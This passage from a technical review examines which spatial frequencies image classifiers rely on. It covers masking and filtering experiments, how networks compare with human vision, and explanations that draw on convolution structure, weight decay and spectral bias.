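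In a different experiment, Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 pictures but tested them on unfiltered ones. Networks trained on the high band got only about 15% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, and those trained on the middle band got about 33%. The unfiltered pictures contain strong low frequencies that the networks had never seen and that swamp everything else, so the result is weak evidence of how much information the high band holds.

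High sufficiency does not mean that a network will use a band when it has a choice. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of experiment on the same data, mostly from tasks where texture matters more than outline, such as classifying tissue slides, textiles and types of ground. They applied the DCT to the whole picture and removed its coefficients one diagonal at a time, starting from the top left corner. Filtering only the test pictures showed that normally trained ResNet-50s depended overwhelmingly on a few of the lowest components. When low components were removed from both the training and test pictures, accuracy rose by as much as 10%, and on tissue slides it rose from 84% to 88%, so the networks did better without the band they had relied on most. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6 points, little more than the variation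 between training runs.

### Following the frequencies through the network

All these experiments compare a network's input with its output. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, examined the layers in between, in two versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on pictures without labels or text. They divided each picture's spectrum into 12 bands, each wider than the last by a constant factor, and calculated the share of the picture's energy in each band. Then they fitted a linear formula that predicts this share from the activations at a given layer. They define a band's accessibility as the correlation between the predicted and actual shares on pictures not used in the fitting.

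Average accessibility was 0.26 to 0.42 after the first layer, 0.71 to 0.76 around the middle of the network, and 0.52 to 0.63 after the last layer. CLIP then projects the last layer's output to a shorter vector that it can compare with text. This lowered accessibility on ImageNet pictures by less than 0.01, no more than a random projection to the same length did. DINOv2 instead gathers the picture into one summary token, which lowered accessibility by 0.087 even though the vector's length didn't change. The loss was largest at low to middle frequencies.

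Some of the rise in the first half comes from the method. Kitessa and Zhao represent the first stage by averaging its output over all patches. That stage is linear in the pixels, so its average depends only on the average patch, and no linear formula can compute an energy, which is a sum of squares, from that. The detail is still in the individual patches, where the next layer can use it. The later fall is better evidence that frequency information becomes harder to read. But the network may not rely on information just because it is accessible. It may accurately encode how much fine detail a picture has and never use that for the label, or the formula may succeed because forests have more fine detail than skies and the network has recognised a forest.

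### Why the findings conflict

Some of the contradictions between studies disappear once each study is labelled by what it measures. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, report that networks exploit high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, which is compatible with a heat map that shows high sensitivity at high frequencies. A paper's own wording can make it hard to tell what was measured. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use "reliance" for the spectrum of a network's adversarial perturbations, which shows where small changes do the most damage and is therefore a measure of sensitivity. They then compare it with the band that people need for recognition, which was measured differently, by covering parts of the spectrum with noise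 (critical band masking).

Studies also divide low from high frequencies at different points. In a 32-pixel picture, Jo and Bengio's filter keeps a wave at 10 cycles per image as a low frequency, while the 7-cycle filter of Yin and colleagues removes it as a high one. Krishnamachari and colleagues, who split the range up to 16 cycles into thirds, would place it in the middle third. The two rings that mattered most in Abello and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests would span roughly 3 to 12 cycles if the spectrum followed 1/f² exactly, so most of their "higher" frequencies would pass through Jo and Bengio's low-pass filter. Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a "high-pass" filter applied to its input, and it reached 93.8% accuracy. By their definition, this filter removes only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or exactly down, so even a wave with one cycle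 in each direction gets through.

The results also depend on what a method holds equal between bands. Heat maps add the same amount of energy at every frequency, while Abello and colleagues remove the same amount from every band. Photographs have little energy per component at high frequencies, so adding equal energy tends to make high frequencies look important, and removing equal energy groups them into one very wide ring. When Abello and colleagues ranked rings by lost accuracy, low rings came first on the larger pictures. In the same experiment, middle and high rings came first in every collection when they divided the lost accuracy by the squared pixel change that the removal caused.

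Results also differ between datasets. CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures are the same size, but the same gradient method finds a high-frequency peak on one and a low-frequency peak on the other. Telling similar categories apart seems to need more detail than ordinary classification. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports that on such a task, with pictures of 518 × 518 pixels, strong low-pass filtering made a ResNet-18's accuracy collapse, while high-pass filtering reduced it only gradually.

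Two studies seem to contradict each other on the effect of resolution, but they differ in what they compared and measured. Abello and colleagues found that higher frequencies matter more in small pictures. They compared small digits and objects with large animals and faces, so the task changed along with the size. Şirin and colleagues changed only the size, shrinking the same pictures of ground surfaces from 224 to 112 and then to 56 pixels, and the contribution of the lowest component rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. From its description, that component is the top left DCT coefficient, which holds the average brightness of each colour channel. Abello and colleagues never removed that coefficient.

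Shrinking a photograph removes its highest frequencies. The remaining patterns keep the same number of cycles per image, but that number is now a larger fraction of the highest frequency the image can hold. If a study defines its frequency bands as fractions of that maximum, its results will shift towards higher frequencies for smaller images, even if the network still responds to the same parts of the scene.

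## Do classifiers and people rely on the same frequencies?

Researchers can compare networks with people using critical band masking, a test that both can take. The experimenter adds noise to a picture within a limited band of frequencies and measures how much noise it takes to spoil recognition. If a little noise is enough, the observer must have been using information in or near that band. Harvey Fletcher developed the method for hearing in 1940, and vision researchers later used it to show that people read letters using a single frequency band, 1.6 octaves wide on average. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to photographs, with 14 people and 76 networks.

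### Measuring a channel with noise

The observers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. The procedure was the same for people and networks:

1. Turn the photograph grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, so that added noise rarely pushes a pixel beyond black or white.
2. Add random noise confined to one octave. There were seven octaves, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, and four noise strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 (about 5 to 41 grey levels).
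3. For each octave, find the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
4. Turn this threshold into a score. The score is 4 if the weakest noise was enough, 1 if it took the strongest, and 0 if even the strongest was not enough.
5. Number the octaves x = 0 to 6 and fit a bell curve to the scores, f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²).

The fitted curve is the observer's channel. It is centred at 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image, and its width at half height is 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ octaves. Its peak noise sensitivity is 2^(A − 4).

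Every octave receives the same noise power. The octaves of a photograph also hold roughly equal power, so the noise is about equally strong relative to the picture in each octave. In a Fourier heat map, by contrast, the strength of the single waves relative to the picture varies with frequency. The test measures sensitivity, although noise strong enough to mask a band comes close to removing it. Subramanian and colleagues point out, however, that masking a band and filtering it out give different results in people.

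For people, the fit gave μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42, or a centre of 39.6 cycles per image and a width of 1.00 octave. Noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image ruined recognition, and noise elsewhere did little harm. This narrow range is surprising because photographs show objects and parts of all sizes. The networks' channels were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide, so every network was also vulnerable to noise at higher and lower frequencies that have little effect on people's recognition.

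The human width of 1.00 octaves is less precise than its two decimal places imply. The fitted curve is about 2 in the octaves at 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 in the other five, so the width depends on two scores. The curve peaks midway between those two octaves, where no noise band was centred. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The scores are also so coarse that many networks share the same fitted curve. But even the narrowest network channel was wider than either human average, so the difference in width between people and networks looks real.

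### Shape bias

Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether a network's channel predicts its shape bias. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape in tests on cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People score between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the study, while most of the 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher. Networks with narrower channels tended to have more shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variance between networks, and width, centre and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51%.

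The evidence is mixed on whether texture is high-frequency, shape is low-frequency, and shape bias is a preference for low frequencies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks that handled low-pass filtered pictures better tended to have more shape bias (a rank correlation of 0.66). However, the standard ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy on such pictures and had a shape bias of only 0.21, while a network trained on pictures with scrambled textures kept 56% and had a shape bias of 0.81.

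A training experiment suggests that the strength of a frequency component matters more than its frequency. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50s on pictures degraded to imitate human sight as it matures from birth to age 25. Early pictures were blurred, had faint colours and lacked low-contrast detail because a threshold removed their weaker frequency components. They tested the networks only on sharp pictures. The full programme raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.85. The contrast threshold alone raised it to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. Lu and colleagues explain that strong components mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is large.

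There is also a dispute about what shape bias measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), criticises the cue-conflict pictures because the texture covers the background as well as the object, and because it brings colour and bits of outline with it. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recorded how much of their accuracy 20 people and a range of networks kept:

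| | Texture smoothed | Picture cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | Picture cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The smoothing removed about half of the pictures' high-frequency energy, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy. It lost far more when shuffling broke up shapes a few dozen pixels across, though shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may have caused some of that loss. These results are compatible with the low shape-bias scores. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), cue-conflict pictures show which cue dominates when two disagree, not how much normal recognition depends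 on each. A classifier can follow texture in every cue-conflict picture and still not need it when shape and texture agree.

The table also shows how much the comparison with people depends on the network. The CLIP transformer lost about as much accuracy as people did under every treatment, and modern training more than doubled the accuracy the ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle.

### Would a narrower channel make a network robust?

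Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust to adversarial perturbations, since people have a narrow channel and such perturbations rarely fool them. They attacked the networks with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1, or about 26 grey levels. Narrower channels went with more robustness among networks without adversarial training, but with less among adversarially trained ones. In the adversarially trained group, the channel's width, centre and peak noise sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in robustness.

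The adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training, so adversarial training must have widened the measured channel. It made the networks better at resisting attacks but also more easily disturbed by noise that people can ignore. This is a problem for the suggestion, because the one intervention in the study that clearly improved robustness made the channel less like the human one.

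The 66% is weak evidence, though. Three of the ten networks in the series were too inaccurate on low-contrast pictures to be tested, according to the supplement. With the remaining seven, three unrelated predictors would explain half the variance on average by chance. Width and peak noise sensitivity each passed a strict significance test alone. But the link with width disappeared under a more usual attack with a budget of 4/255, which even lightly trained networks resisted. The opposite trend among ordinary networks remained under that attack, but at the larger budget most of those networks had so little robustness that there was not much variation to explain.

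The fixed 50% threshold causes a further problem. Gavrikov and Keuper note that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. If a network's accuracy is 55% without noise, a little noise in any octave will push it below 50%, and its channel will appear wide and sensitive whatever frequencies the network uses. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore measured each network's accuracy relative to its noise-free score. They also tested every noise condition on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, while the original study used about 30 per condition.

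With these changes, the channel's centre was unrelated to any measured kind of robustness or accuracy. Its width was related to adversarial robustness, but the direction is unclear because the paper reports a negative correlation in one place and the opposite in its summary. Overall, the paper concludes that the critical band explains generalization poorly. More direct evidence against the suggestion comes from Shao and colleagues, who trained networks to favour the 28–56 cycle band and found that they became less robust.

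### Blurring pictures makes networks err more like people

A network can be as accurate as a person and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures the overlap between two observers' mistakes, corrected for chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

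Until recently, Imagen, an image generator from Google that can also act as a classifier, had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.31. One explanation was that learning to generate pictures leads to more human-like vision. In *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) suggested a simpler one: Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes high frequencies. They did the same to the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open-source version of CLIP, without retraining it. They then tested it on a standard set of 17 experiments with distorted pictures, sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures, which people had seen for 200 milliseconds each.

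| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, no filter | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The blur was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. For the last row, Wolff and colleagues used an optimiser to set how much of each frequency to keep to maximise error consistency, and the result was also a low-pass filter. They fitted and tested that filter on the same pictures, so its small lead over plain blurring may not mean anything. Blurring or shrinking the images also helped almost all the other networks they tried, including convolutional ones. A ResNet-101 given slightly more blurred images reached a shape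 bias of 0.8.

The increase in shape bias is much larger than the one Lu and colleagues got by blurring pictures during training. This is probably because blurring a test picture removes the competing texture, whereas a network trained on blurred pictures and tested on sharp ones can still rely on the texture. Shape bias is also easy to inflate, since this benchmark ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so the gain in error consistency is more convincing.

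Some of that gain may come simply from the change in accuracy. A network that makes no errors can't share any with people, so its κ is 0, and κ can be high only if the network is about as accurate as people. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, which is the human average. But lower accuracy isn't enough by itself, since high-pass filters reduced accuracy drastically and error consistency with people was low.

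Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to early human vision. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a striped pattern can be at each frequency before people stop seeing it. For glimpses of 200 milliseconds, it resembles a low-pass filter. Using this function as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the blur. The researchers also think their result fits the idea of narrowing the network's channel to match the human one.

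That last connection is doubtful. In a 224-pixel picture, the blur that makes OpenCLIP's errors most human-like halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles per image and leaves only 2% at 40 cycles, the centre of the human channel in the masking experiment. It therefore nearly removes the band that people supposedly need most. The difference in viewing time may explain part of this, since people in the masking experiment could look for as long as they liked. Weakening a component also differs from covering it with noise, because a network may still use a faint pattern if nothing obscures it. So far, both experiments support the broad claim that networks use fine detail which people do without, but they disagree about where the human band lies.

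### Can networks see what people can see?

Differences between people and networks might arise at any stage of recognition. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested a more basic ability, the detection of faint patterns, in the image encoders of 45 models, including versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SAM-2 (a model that outlines objects). They showed each encoder a plain grey picture and the same picture with a faint patch of stripes, then measured the angle between the two lists of numbers it produced. A larger angle means that the encoder responds more strongly to the stripes. They repeated this over many frequencies and contrasts, and with coloured stripes, noise, different patch sizes and different brightness levels.

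People detect stripes best at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of the visual field, and less well at higher and lower frequencies. None of the encoders followed this curve. DINOv2 came closest to its general shape, with a peak at middle frequencies, while the responses of OpenCLIP and SAM-2 rose and fell irregularly.

The match was much better for contrast masking, where people find a pattern harder to see on top of a similar one. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP showed nearly the same loss of sensitivity as people as the background pattern got stronger. Both also responded about equally to clearly visible stripes of different frequencies, as people do, except at the lowest frequencies. Cai and colleagues plausibly suggest that training gives networks little chance to learn human detection limits because photographs often contain visible patterns on top of other patterns, but rarely a barely visible pattern on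 plain grey. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

The test assumes a screen with 60 pixels per degree, so a 224-pixel picture spans 3.7 degrees and the frequencies people see most easily fall at roughly 7 to 15 cycles per image. That is one to two octaves below the centre of the channel people use to recognise objects, so a rule based on visibility could be a poor guide to recognition even for human viewers.

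### The mismatch with JPEG

JPEG's example quantization tables follow such a rule, and Cai and colleagues found that networks differed most from people in detection. In the top row of the luminance table, the quantization steps rise from 10 to 24 between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and from 40 to 61 between 70 and 98. At quality 50, the encoder therefore keeps the human recognition band fairly precisely and rounds the octave above it much more coarsely. A network channel four octaves wide and centred at 40 cycles would run from 10 cycles to beyond the highest frequency in the image, so it would include most of the detail that JPEG rounds coarsely.

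JPEG can also preserve information that a classifier doesn't need. For example, the encoder uses bits to keep a gradient in the sky smooth because people would notice steps in it, even if the sky has no bearing on the label.

We can't tell from a classifier's channel how much JPEG compression will lower its accuracy. Masking experiments test how noise in a band disturbs a network, but JPEG mostly sets weak fine patterns to zero. A network may be sensitive to noise in a band whose removal changes few of its answers. Still, the mismatch between human and network channels is a reason to look for JPEG quantization tables designed for networks.

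## Why do networks come to rely on these frequencies?

A quantization table designed for one network will suit another only if both rely on the same frequencies. Whether they do depends on why they rely on them. The cause may be the training images, the network's design or the way training adjusts the weights.

### Fine detail that predicts the label

The best-known explanation is that high-frequency patterns in the pictures can help predict the label. Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each picture into a low part, with all components up to r cycles per image, and a high part with the rest. They assume that people label a picture by its low part alone. Within a collection, the high part may also correlate with the label, as the fine texture of feathers might with "bird". Training strengthens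 any pattern that lowers the loss, so a network can learn to use both parts. This differs from overfitting, where a network memorises accidents of its training pictures, because the fine pattern also helps with new pictures.

They illustrate this with eight CIFAR-10 test pictures split at 12 cycles. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified the high-frequency parts correctly, although people can hardly see anything in them. It misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost the same as the originals. Such pictures are exceptions. When Lin and colleagues tested a normally trained network on all CIFAR-10 test pictures with the same split, it classified 81.5% of the low-frequency parts correctly and 15.9% of the high-frequency parts.

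Haohan Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. It needed 300 epochs (passes through the training pictures) to reach an accuracy that took 100 epochs with the true labels. During training, they tested both networks on low-passed training pictures with a cut-off of 4 cycles. The network with true labels classified about 40% of these correctly after one epoch, while the one with shuffled labels learned almost nothing that helped it classify them. So networks learn broad patterns first only when those patterns predict the labels.

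The researchers suggest that broad patterns come first because they hold across more pictures, so that using them lowers the loss fastest. To test this, they trained networks on one part of each picture and measured accuracy on unfiltered test pictures:

| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
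| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks classified more than 93% of their own training pictures correctly, so even those trained on the high-frequency part found rules there. Those rules failed on unfiltered pictures, but the networks had not seen the strong broad patterns in such pictures during training, so their low scores do not prove that the high-frequency part lacks information. The similar experiment by Krishnamachari and colleagues has the same limitation.

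### Strength and class consistency

Lin and colleagues distinguished two properties that might lead a network to use a frequency band. Spectral density is how strong the band is in the images. Class consistency is how reliably the band's content correlates with the label.

They first tracked the order of learning on CIFAR-10 by computing the spectrum of the loss gradient after every epoch. The peak of the spectrum started at low frequencies, moved through the middle band, reached the high band after about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs, so the long period of learning high frequencies added little accuracy.

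To change the strength of the high band, they passed the pictures through convolution filters that added a peak at high frequencies, then put the original low frequencies back. In one version of the dataset, every picture went through the same filters. In another, each class had its own filters, so the added detail carried a signature of the class. Both versions had the same target spectrum. Lin and colleagues then tested each network on the part of its test pictures above 12 cycles:

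- 27.2% accuracy after training on ordinary pictures
- 15.5% with the same filters for every class
- 68.2% with separate filters for each class

Extra strength alone did not make the network use the high band. In the first few epochs, however, the gradient spectra for the two modified datasets were similar to each other and to the spectra of the images. Lin and colleagues conclude that strength mainly determines the order in which the network learns frequencies, while class consistency mainly determines which ones it can use after training.

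The class signatures were artificial, so they show only that a network will use a clue planted in the high band. In a second experiment, which used natural detail, Lin and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from another class, and labelled the hybrid with the second picture's class. To a person, the hybrid looks like the first picture, so the label seems wrong. A network trained on hybrids reached 64.2% accuracy on normal test pictures when shown only their frequencies above 12 cycles, compared with 15.9% for the ordinary network in this experiment. Natural fine detail therefore contains much more information about the label than an ordinary network extracts. (Above 16 cycles, where a 32-pixel picture has only diagonal waves left, both networks were close to chance.) The hybrid-trained network still picked up low frequencies in its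 first epochs, presumably because they were the strongest, although they no longer indicated the right class.

Batch normalization is a common type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Haohan Wang and colleagues also found that networks with these layers used more of both the low- and high-frequency parts of images. They suggest that the rescaling makes weak fine patterns easier to pick up. This fits with another of their results. When they trained networks on the low-frequency parts alone, batch normalization sped up training least at the 4-cycle cut-off, where hardly any fine patterns remained.

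### Why convolutions are sensitive to single waves

The design of convolutional networks contributes a weakness of its own. The derivation of Tsuzuku and Sato's theorem in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, that a stack of linear convolutions is most sensitive to a single wave, is easiest to follow in one dimension. A convolution with weights w turns a row of N pixels, x, into

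y(p) = Σq w(q) · x(p − q)

If x is the wave e^(2πikp/N), the output is

y(p) = Σq w(q) · e^(2πik(p − q)/N) = ŵ(k) · e^(2πikp/N), where ŵ(k) = Σq w(q) · e^(−2πikq/N)

The factor ŵ(k) is the same at every position p, so the output is the same wave, made stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted. This requires the row to wrap around, so that the first pixel follows the last. Each further convolution multiplies the wave by its own factor, so a stack of L layers multiplies it by the product of the L factors, H(k).

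Now add a perturbation δ with Fourier coefficients δ̂(k). The Fourier transform preserves energy, so up to a constant the squared change in the output is

Σk |H(k)|² · |δ̂(k)|²

For a fixed sum of squared pixel changes, the output changes most when the perturbation δ is a single wave at the frequency where |H(k)| is largest.

When layers favour the same frequencies, stacking them strengthens the preference. For example, a layer with weights −1, 2, −1 responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. It multiplies a wave with k cycles across N pixels by 2 − 2cos(2πk/N), which is 4 for the finest wave and 2 for a wave of half that frequency. Five such layers multiply the two waves by 1,024 and 32, so the twofold preference becomes 32-fold.

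A single wave is still the worst case when the picture has colour channels, although the factor for each frequency becomes a small matrix. The same is true with normalization layers and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A layer that shrinks the picture makes certain waves indistinguishable, so the worst case becomes a combination of a few waves. The proof does not cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, or the nonlinear steps between layers. It also concerns how much the output changes, not whether the label changes, and it does not identify the worst frequency, which depends on the trained weights.

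To see whether real networks behave similarly, Tsuzuku and Sato added one and the same wave to every test picture. An attacker can find a good frequency by trial and error, seeing only the predicted labels. This is the share of pictures whose predicted label changed, with the range over four convolutional networks:

| Pictures and perturbation budget | Random noise | Single wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
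| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 5–8% | 51–82% |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 13–26% | 72–96% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 | 8–12% | 35–50% |
| ImageNet, 20/255 | 15–20% | 62–76% |

On ImageNet, the same wave was used for all pictures and all four networks. Other researchers had computed universal perturbations with access to a trained network, and these changed more labels (46–65% at 10/255). The single wave came fairly close, even though it is specified by only two numbers.

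Two comparisons support the link to convolution. A fully connected network, which has no convolutions, lacked such sensitive frequencies in most cases. Changing one pixel as far as possible also almost never changed a convolutional network's answer. On CIFAR-10, this change was similar in size to a 10/255 wave. The wave's squared changes add up to about 0.8 per colour channel (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and a single pixel can contribute at most 1.

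Small kernels also explain why a network that is sensitive to one frequency tends to be sensitive to neighbouring ones. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine weights, so the factor by which it scales a wave changes gradually with the wave's frequency.

But convolutional networks do not always have this weakness. For three of the four networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a wave three times as strong as the one used on CIFAR-10 changed at most 0.4% of the answers.

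### Weight decay and the spectrum of photographs

The trained weights determine which frequency is the worst, and Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, derive those weights for an idealised linear network. The derivation uses weight decay, a standard training technique that adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which keeps weights small unless they are useful. With one layer, one channel and squared error, the weight of frequency component k becomes approximately

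v(k) = v₀(k) · τ(k) / (τ(k) + λ)

Here v₀(k) is the weight without weight decay and τ(k) is the component's variance across the training pictures. A weak component needs a large weight to affect the answer, and weight decay penalizes large weights. In photographs, the fine components are weak, so weight decay shrinks their weights most.

In a network with L layers, v(k) is a product of L factors. For a given v(k), the weight decay penalty is smallest when all the factors are equal in size, and it is then L · |v(k)|^(2/L). This is v(k)² for one layer and 2|v(k)| for two. As L grows, the penalty approaches the same amount for every frequency in use, however small its weight. Weight decay therefore favours using few frequencies more strongly in deep networks. Godfrey and colleagues build on a 2018 proof by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient descent pushes a simple linear convolutional network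 towards solutions with a small penalty of much the same kind, even without weight decay. Researchers call a preference that comes from the training procedure, and not from the loss, an implicit bias.

The theory predicts that a network's sensitivity follows the spectrum of its training pictures, and follows it more closely with more layers and stronger weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on nonlinear networks, averaging gradients over each ring of frequencies so that larger rings would not score higher just because they contain more frequencies. For networks with kernels as large as the picture, all three predictions held on CIFAR-10. They also held when the researchers removed every component up to 8 cycles in each direction from the training pictures, so that the spectrum peaked at middle frequencies. VGG networks, a standard convolutional design without residual connections,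 also followed the training spectrum, but depth had no clear effect when they were trained on unfiltered pictures.

The predictions could fail for networks with residual connections, a serious limitation because ResNet-50 and many other networks in this research have them. They also failed for a network trained without the usual loss for labelled pictures. Networks trained on pictures without low frequencies were still sensitive to the very lowest ones, although the linear theory predicts no sensitivity there. In many cases they were more sensitive there than untrained networks, so the sensitivity was not simply left over from the random starting weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that it comes from the nonlinear steps, small kernels and pooling.

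They also conclude that sensitivity should fall steadily with frequency in natural images, but this holds only if v₀ does not rise. Suppose instead that every frequency correlates equally well with the label. Without weight decay, weak components then need proportionally larger weights to count as much as strong ones. With τ = 100/f² and λ = 1, the formula gives:

| Frequency f | Strength √τ | Weight without decay | Weight with decay | Contribution with decay (weight × strength) |
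| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The weight is the model's sensitivity, and the contribution corresponds roughly to its reliance. With weight decay, this model is most sensitive to middle frequencies but relies most on the lowest. Without weight decay, it would be most sensitive to the highest frequencies. This difference between sensitivity and reliance could help explain why sensitivity tests have found peaks at middle and high frequencies in networks that lose the most accuracy without low frequencies, though a linear model is much simpler than a ResNet-50.

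Measurements of trained weights give the weight-decay prediction some support. Jiahao Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and measured the high-frequency energy in the first layer's kernels. It grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it, and test accuracy was 92.0% without weight decay and 94.5% with it. Lu describes weight decay as a low-pass filter, but the measure ignores low-frequency energy, so it can't distinguish low-pass filtering from shrinking all frequencies equally. The networks' behaviour is stronger evidence. The one trained with weight decay did over 6 points better on low-resolution pictures, which suggests that it depended less on fine detail, but it did worse on pictures with random noise.

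### Spectral bias and the two meanings of frequency

Neural networks tend to learn simple, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrates this by training networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves, with a single number as input. The networks learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn.

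*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) explains this through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes a very wide network's output on another. The kernel divides the function the network has to learn into patterns, each learned at its own speed. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother patterns are easier to learn.

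It is tempting to infer that networks learn the blurry content of pictures first, but "frequency" has a different meaning here. In spectral bias, it describes how quickly the output changes as the whole input changes, not how quickly brightness changes within one picture. A function can be low in one sense and high in the other:

- The strength of the finest checkerboard in a picture is a linear function of the pixels. It varies as slowly as a function can, yet it depends only on the highest spatial frequency.
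- Suppose a picture's label is "odd" or "even" according to its average grey level, rounded to a whole number. The label depends only on the component at 0 cycles, yet it flips 255 times between a black picture and a white one.

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) studied both kinds of frequency in image classifiers. They made the CIFAR-10 training labels slightly uncertain, by an amount that rose and fell as a sine wave across the space of possible pictures, and measured how readily networks learned the wave. Networks learned slow waves almost at once but did not learn sufficiently fast ones within 250 epochs. The researchers also made the wave run along a chosen spatial frequency, so that the uncertainty rose and fell as that component of the picture grew stronger. Networks learned the wave most readily along the low spatial frequencies common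 in photographs.

Good classification takes more than smoothness, though. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also measured how the output changed as they blended one test picture linearly into another. In more accurate networks, the output varied more slowly between pictures of the same class but more quickly between pictures of different classes.

A linear model may explain why the two meanings of frequency coincide in photographs. When it is trained by gradient descent with squared error, the weight of each component approaches its final value as 1 − e^(−τt), where t is training time and τ is again the component's variance. Godfrey and colleagues give a more general form of this formula. With a 1/f² spectrum, a component at 10 cycles takes 100 times as long to learn as one at 1 cycle. The model learns high-variance components first, and in photographs these are the low-frequency ones. Lin and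 colleagues observed the same order. If variance sets the order, images with a different spectrum should produce a different one.

### Frequency shortcuts

Artificial pictures can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four datasets of 32 × 32-pixel pictures from chosen waves. In each dataset, one class contained waves from only one of four frequency bands, with a different band for each dataset. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four datasets, even when its waves came from the highest band.

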